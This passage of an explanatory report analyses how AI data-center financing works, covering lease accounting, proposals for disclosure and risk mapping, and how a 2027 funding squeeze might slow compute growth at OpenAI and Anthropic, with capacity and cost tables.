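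The main objection is that managers would have to estimate those probabilities and could choose convenient ones. Shops and airlines also sign leases with options to renew, so a rule written for data centers could add large and doubtful liabilities to many other companies' accounts. Requiring Meta to include the Hyperion venture's debt would be simpler, but lawyers could design the next deal to fall outside the new definition of control.

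Rating agencies already adjust for leases, and buyers of Hyperion's bonds seem to have understood that they were relying on Meta. New rules would therefore help shareholders more than specialist lenders. Helping shareholders is still worthwhile, since Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the deal was mainly meant to protect Meta's share price.

### Better disclosure and a map of who owes whom

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, could act without changing the accounting rules. Van Nieuwerburgh wants companies to disclose more about these obligations than the brief footnotes in their quarterly and annual reports. A useful table would list each large guarantee, the most the company might have to pay, and when payment could fall due.

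Companies could reasonably object that disclosure would reveal too much about their plans to competitors and landlords. But Anthropic disclosed its main contracts in detail in its prospectus and still raised a record sum, which suggests companies can withstand this. Expectations for its credit rating fell after investors saw the details, which is some evidence that disclosure changes how investors judge risk. A bigger limitation is that the SEC's rules for listed companies do not cover most private landlords and project companies.

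Van Nieuwerburgh's most ambitious proposal is for the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and other regulators to map the full chain of claims on each major project. For every campus, the map would show the owner, the lenders, the tenant, whoever guarantees the construction and resale value, and whoever would take the loss if demand fell short. Regulators could then see, for example, that 12 insurers were all relying on the same guarantee. He says the aim is to help investors price the risk and help regulators spot concentrations of it early, without stopping investment.

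Officials at the Federal Reserve have recognized the gap. They said AI financing in "opaque private markets warranted monitoring" and mentioned private credit's links with insurers and banks, according to minutes of the January meeting quoted by Invezz (2026). Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed out that some of these lending arrangements have not been through a full credit cycle, according to Treasury Today. Fortune (2026) published a proposal to go further and sometimes put financial stability ahead of the Fed's goals for inflation and employment, which would be a much larger change than a map requires.

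Mapping the risk would be difficult because states regulate insurers, several federal agencies share responsibility for banks, and some funds and lenders are outside the country. The map would also go out of date quickly. Meta's commitments on leases that had not started almost doubled in six months, so a map that took a year to compile would miss a large part of the risk.

A map would not reduce anyone's debt either. If it showed that a few banks had lent too much, regulators would still have to make them hold more capital or limit their lending, which could push the loans toward less regulated funds. A map might also encourage lenders to expect a rescue, because an official list of the most important projects could look to investors like a list of those the government would save. Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, has already asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail, according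 to The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*. Regulators could reduce expectations of a rescue by publishing only totals, but investors would then get less of the information Van Nieuwerburgh wants them to have.

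## What would a funding squeeze in 2027 do to the growth of frontier computing power?

A funding squeeze in 2027 would barely change how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic have that year, but it could slow growth sharply in 2028 and 2029. Developers are already building most of the capacity due in 2027, and both firms probably have enough cash to keep renting computing power until the end of that year. If outside funding stopped completely at that point, OpenAI could afford only about half the capacity it hopes to have by then, even if it met its revenue forecast. A milder squeeze would slow growth less, because shortages of electricity and chips already limit how fast anyone can expand.

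### How fast is computing power growing?

OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its rented data centers can draw, and the figure has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic has not published a comparable series. The 2025 figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Capacity at year end | OpenAI | Anthropic |
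|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5–6 GW | about 5 GW |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 12 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2028 (forecast) | | over 15 GW |

OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI used 12 GW to illustrate that forecast. Anthropic's forecasts come from Measured AI, a construction newsletter, as reported in Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026).

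Computing power has grown faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. OpenAI's total rose from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fastest, at about four times a year compared with three for OpenAI.

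The forecasts already include a slowdown. OpenAI's capacity nearly triples in 2026 but only slightly more than doubles in 2027, and Anthropic's growth falls from about 3.6-fold in 2026 to 1.6-fold in 2028. Some slowing in 2027 or 2028 would therefore not be evidence of a squeeze.

Both firms have far more capacity on order than in use. Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 GW between October 2025 and early September 2026, according to a count by The Information, cited by 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, but it is unclear how much of that it has ordered. It was still signing contracts in November, including one for 457 MW over six years (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

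Orders can take years to become working computers. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW of computing capacity, and Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of it by the end of 2026.

### When would a squeeze show up?

A data center usually takes 18 to 24 months to build after permitting, so most of the effect of a squeeze in 2027 would appear in late 2028 and 2029. In July 2026, the developer TeraWulf disclosed a lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028 (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). A site in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, should have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is nearly three times the total computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

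Some projects raised their money early enough to escape a squeeze. Epoch AI found that the companies building five sites for Anthropic borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began, for 1.43 GW of computing load, or $10.6 billion per GW. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power equipment would cost $13 billion per GW of total power, which is about $15.6 billion per GW of computing load, so the loans cover roughly two-thirds of the cost. If the developers supply the rest, these buildings can open even if lenders refuse every new project.

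The buildings still need computers, which make up about two-thirds of a campus's cost and arrive last. In May 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to install hardware and start earning from it; by the end of that year, it took weeks. A shortage of money for chips would therefore affect computing power much sooner than a shortage of money for buildings.

| What loses its funding in early 2027 | When capacity falls short |
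|---|---|
| Racks for finished buildings | within months |
| Buildings already under construction | late 2027 and 2028 |
| Sites with permits but no construction | late 2028 and 2029 |
| Sites without permits | 2029 or later |

A firm can avoid most of the delay by taking over computers that someone else has already installed. Anthropic signed its first contract with SpaceX in May 2026 and received the capacity over May and June, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). But such a deal only moves computing power from one company to another.

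The delay also means that firms must order capacity before they know how much their customers will want. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide" (24/7 Wall St. (2026)). A firm that orders less during a squeeze could be short of computers two years later, when customers have returned.

### How much computing can a firm's own revenue support?

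Only the building cost in this calculation, $41 billion per GW in 2025, comes from Van Nieuwerburgh. The rents, the scenarios and their effects on growth are inferences from company figures.

In 2025, a rough estimate for renting one gigawatt on a long contract was $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Newer figures are mostly consistent with that. The capacity in the first three rows below is an average that assumes steady growth during the year.

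| | Yearly cost | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | 1.25 GW | $13 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 3.7 GW | $14 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualized | $39 billion | 3.6 GW | $11 billion |
| Anthropic's contract with Nscale | $7.4 billion | 0.46 GW | $16 billion |
| Anthropic's Louisiana campus, analyst's estimate | $2.4 billion | 0.33 GW | $7 billion |

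The Louisiana figure may be low because it is one analyst's estimate of the cost of leasing the chips. The two firms' overall spending is a better guide, so the examples here use $13 billion for OpenAI and $11 billion for Anthropic. The capacity a firm can afford is then:

gigawatts = (revenue + outside money − other costs) ÷ yearly rent per GW

In the third quarter, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $68 billion and non-computing costs of about $31 billion a year. The remaining $37 billion would rent 3.4 GW, about what it was using, so Anthropic could keep that capacity without outside money. This fits its prospectus, which showed positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). To support the 9.5 GW forecast for the end of 2027, Anthropic would need revenue of about $136 billion a year, twice the third-quarter rate.

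OpenAI is much more dependent on investors. Its annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and its costs other than computing are about $30 billion. That leaves about $20 billion, enough to rent 1.5 GW of computing power, which is less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 is $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of outside money, including unspent cash that investors have already paid in. The table shows the average capacity OpenAI could afford over the year if either figure were lower.

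| Outside money used | Revenue of $105 billion | Revenue of $75 billion | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 8.8 GW | 6.5 GW | 4.6 GW |
| $20 billion | 7.3 GW | 5.0 GW | 3.1 GW |
| None | 5.8 GW | 3.5 GW | 1.5 GW |

OpenAI's financial and capacity forecasts are consistent, because the plan's 8.8 GW is almost exactly the average for a firm that grows from 5.5 GW to 12 GW during the year. If revenue met the plan but outside funding halved, OpenAI would reach about 9 GW instead of 12 GW, growing 1.7-fold over the year instead of 2.2-fold. With no outside funding, it would end the year at about 6 GW, only slightly more than it started with.

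Weak sales would slow the growth of computing power more than reluctant investors would. OpenAI would have about 3 GW less computing power if it lost all outside funding, and more than 4 GW less if its revenue stayed at $50 billion. The two would probably happen together, since investors are most reluctant when sales disappoint.

OpenAI should start 2027 with more than $100 billion in cash, so it would not have to make these cuts that year even if investors provided no new money. The lower rows fit 2028 better than 2027. If OpenAI had 12 GW of computing power by then, $105 billion in revenue and no cash reserves, it could pay for only 5.8 GW.

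The suppliers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power could run into trouble before the two firms do, because they pay for a gigawatt of capacity before they can rent it out. The two firms' forecasts imply 11 GW of additional capacity in 2027. At the paper's 2027 price of about $44 billion per GW, that would cost nearly $490 billion, about half of what the five hyperscalers will probably spend that year. The suppliers have to raise more than three dollars for every dollar of first-year rent. If they could raise only half the money, the two firms' combined capacity would grow by about half, instead of doubling, in the year those sites were due to open.

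### Which projects would go first?

Developers would probably cancel or postpone the sites where they have spent least. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University policy center, considers a bust confined to the technology industry. In that case, Ramzanali expects hyperscalers to halt data center construction, especially at sites they do not own, and some smaller cloud companies to fail.

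A funding squeeze would make it hard for OpenAI to find the new support it needs for the second phase of its planned campus in Ohio. In August, Nvidia reduced its proposed guarantee for the project from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The smaller guarantee covers only the first phase, which accounts for 4.25 GW of the campus's 8 GW (Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Nvidia's support per gigawatt hardly changed, at up to $28 billion compared with about $31 billion if the original guarantee covered all 8 GW.

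Anthropic has less freedom to cut its spending on computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable. These contracts would sustain Anthropic's capacity in a squeeze, as long as the company could pay for them.

### Where would the computers go?

Existing computers would keep running through a funding squeeze on AI firms, because their owners would use them or rent them to someone else, as SpaceX has done. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 2026 it rented to Anthropic all of its first large data center in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second.

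Hyperscalers such as Google, Meta and Amazon could absorb much of whatever computing power OpenAI gave up, because they also run recommendation systems, cloud services and models of their own. The five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world would have as many computers as before, but a smaller share would be used for frontier models.

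Spare capacity would also lower the hourly price of renting AI chips, which rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If the price fell by 30%, Anthropic's $37 billion would support 4.8 GW rather than 3.4 GW. A firm with plenty of cash could therefore grow quickly during a squeeze that forced its competitors to shrink.

Capacity could also change hands through a merger. A buyer of OpenAI would get its customers and models, but also its computing commitments of roughly $700 billion. Only a few companies could take on those commitments, and several of them already supply OpenAI. Those suppliers might rather renegotiate their contracts or wait for the capacity to come back to them than buy the company.

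Government support could keep abandoned data centers running for other uses. Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI firms and wants Congress to turn these data centers into a public cloud and pay for research that companies stop funding. That plan would give university researchers more computing power, but it would not restore the expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government did rescue companies, he wants the public to receive something in return, such as shares.

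### Would firms cut training or service to customers?

A firm short of cash has good reason to move chips from research and training to serving customers, because customers pay immediately. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between the two in 2025. If it had 5.5 GW with the same split and could not expand, a 50% increase in the capacity needed for customers would raise their share from 2.75 GW to about 4.1 GW. That would leave about 1.4 GW for research and training, half as much as before.

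This incentive appears strong. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic could earn $1.3 billion or more a month if it used all of the Louisiana campus to serve customers, while paying about $200 million for the chips. These are investors' and analysts' estimates, and they assume enough customers are waiting. Anthropic also expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on serving customers, so it has a lot of computing it could move from training to serving.

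This works well if investors become nervous while customers still want more than the firm can supply. If the squeeze came from weak sales, the firm would have no customers for the extra chips. It would have to give up capacity, or keep paying for it and use it for research.

### Is money the main limit?

In late 2026, power and chips seem to limit the leading firms more than money does. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that electricity was the binding constraint in many locations, since grid connections and permits can take several years. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both firms were looking in September for sites of only 20–30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running late.

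Chipmakers have also struggled to keep up with demand. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processors (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

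These shortages would soften the effect of a mild squeeze. Suppose lenders were willing to fund 15 GW of new capacity a year, but suppliers could provide chips and power for only 10 GW. If funding fell by a third, it would still cover all 10 GW. If it fell by half, it would cover only 7.5 GW, and construction would drop by a quarter.

Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe their first chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW through 2028. This is good evidence that a fast-growing AI firm can borrow during a boom, but weaker evidence about a squeeze, because Broadcom and Google supported most of the debt and could become less willing to help.

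The Information took the opposite view when it introduced a panel on AI financing, calling capital, not computing power, the main bottleneck. The panelists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and have weaker credit than the hyperscalers. Both views can be right, since money may already be limiting these three companies while Anthropic is waiting for electricity.

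Firms with spare cash can also get around some physical limits. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic paid $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators (Stan 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). That is $2 billion per GW, about 5% of the cost of a campus and the same amount Van Nieuwerburgh allows for grid connections and other power infrastructure. This is little to pay for opening a campus a year earlier, but a firm without spare cash would have to wait for the grid.

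### What would slower growth do to AI progress?

Epoch AI has mostly argued that slower growth in computing power would delay new models but not stop progress. It estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If spending on new chips stayed level, the number of chips in use would keep rising for several years, the chips would improve, and firms could still train new models with the computers they had.

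How long a delay would last depends on how quickly better methods make up for missing chips. If computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*)

The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that better methods also triple what a firm can do with the same computers each year.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Years to grow tenfold | With better methods |
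|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 1.5 |

If annual growth in computing power fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold, the next tenfold gain would arrive about seven months later with those better methods, and four years later without them.

Efficiency gains have made it easier to serve customers. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But newer chips probably account for part of that difference, and a firm short of cash would buy fewer of them.

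Finding better methods takes computing power too. Most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not the final training of models. A firm that halved this work to serve more customers would have fewer chances to find improvements, so the assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate is probably too optimistic in a severe squeeze.

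A funding squeeze in 2027 would bring forward a slowdown that was already likely around the end of the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. In Epoch AI's example, two firms that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

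### Which firms and countries would gain?

Google would probably gain the most of any frontier developer from a funding squeeze. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's 1.74 million. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power and used only part of it for frontier models. It could give DeepMind more of this computing power without borrowing, although it has promised some of it to customers, including Anthropic.

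Anthropic's cash would protect it in 2027, but the company depends on its competitors for computers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce that risk, it has begun leasing equipment for data centers that partners will run for it. The leases make it somewhat less dependent on those competitors but add $125.2 billion in fixed payments over five years, excluding interest.

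OpenAI has the most to lose from a funding squeeze because it has planned the largest expansion and relies most on investors to pay for it. SpaceXAI and Meta can draw on money from other businesses, but both had less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. They could catch up during a squeeze only if their parent companies kept spending while OpenAI cut back.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chinese laboratories make many of the leading open models. If American firms slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gap could close quickly.

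However, a shortage of money in the United States would not give Chinese laboratories more chips. They also learn from American research and products, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. And if Google or Anthropic took over the computers that OpenAI could no longer afford, the best American model might improve almost as fast as before, even with fewer American companies competing to build it.
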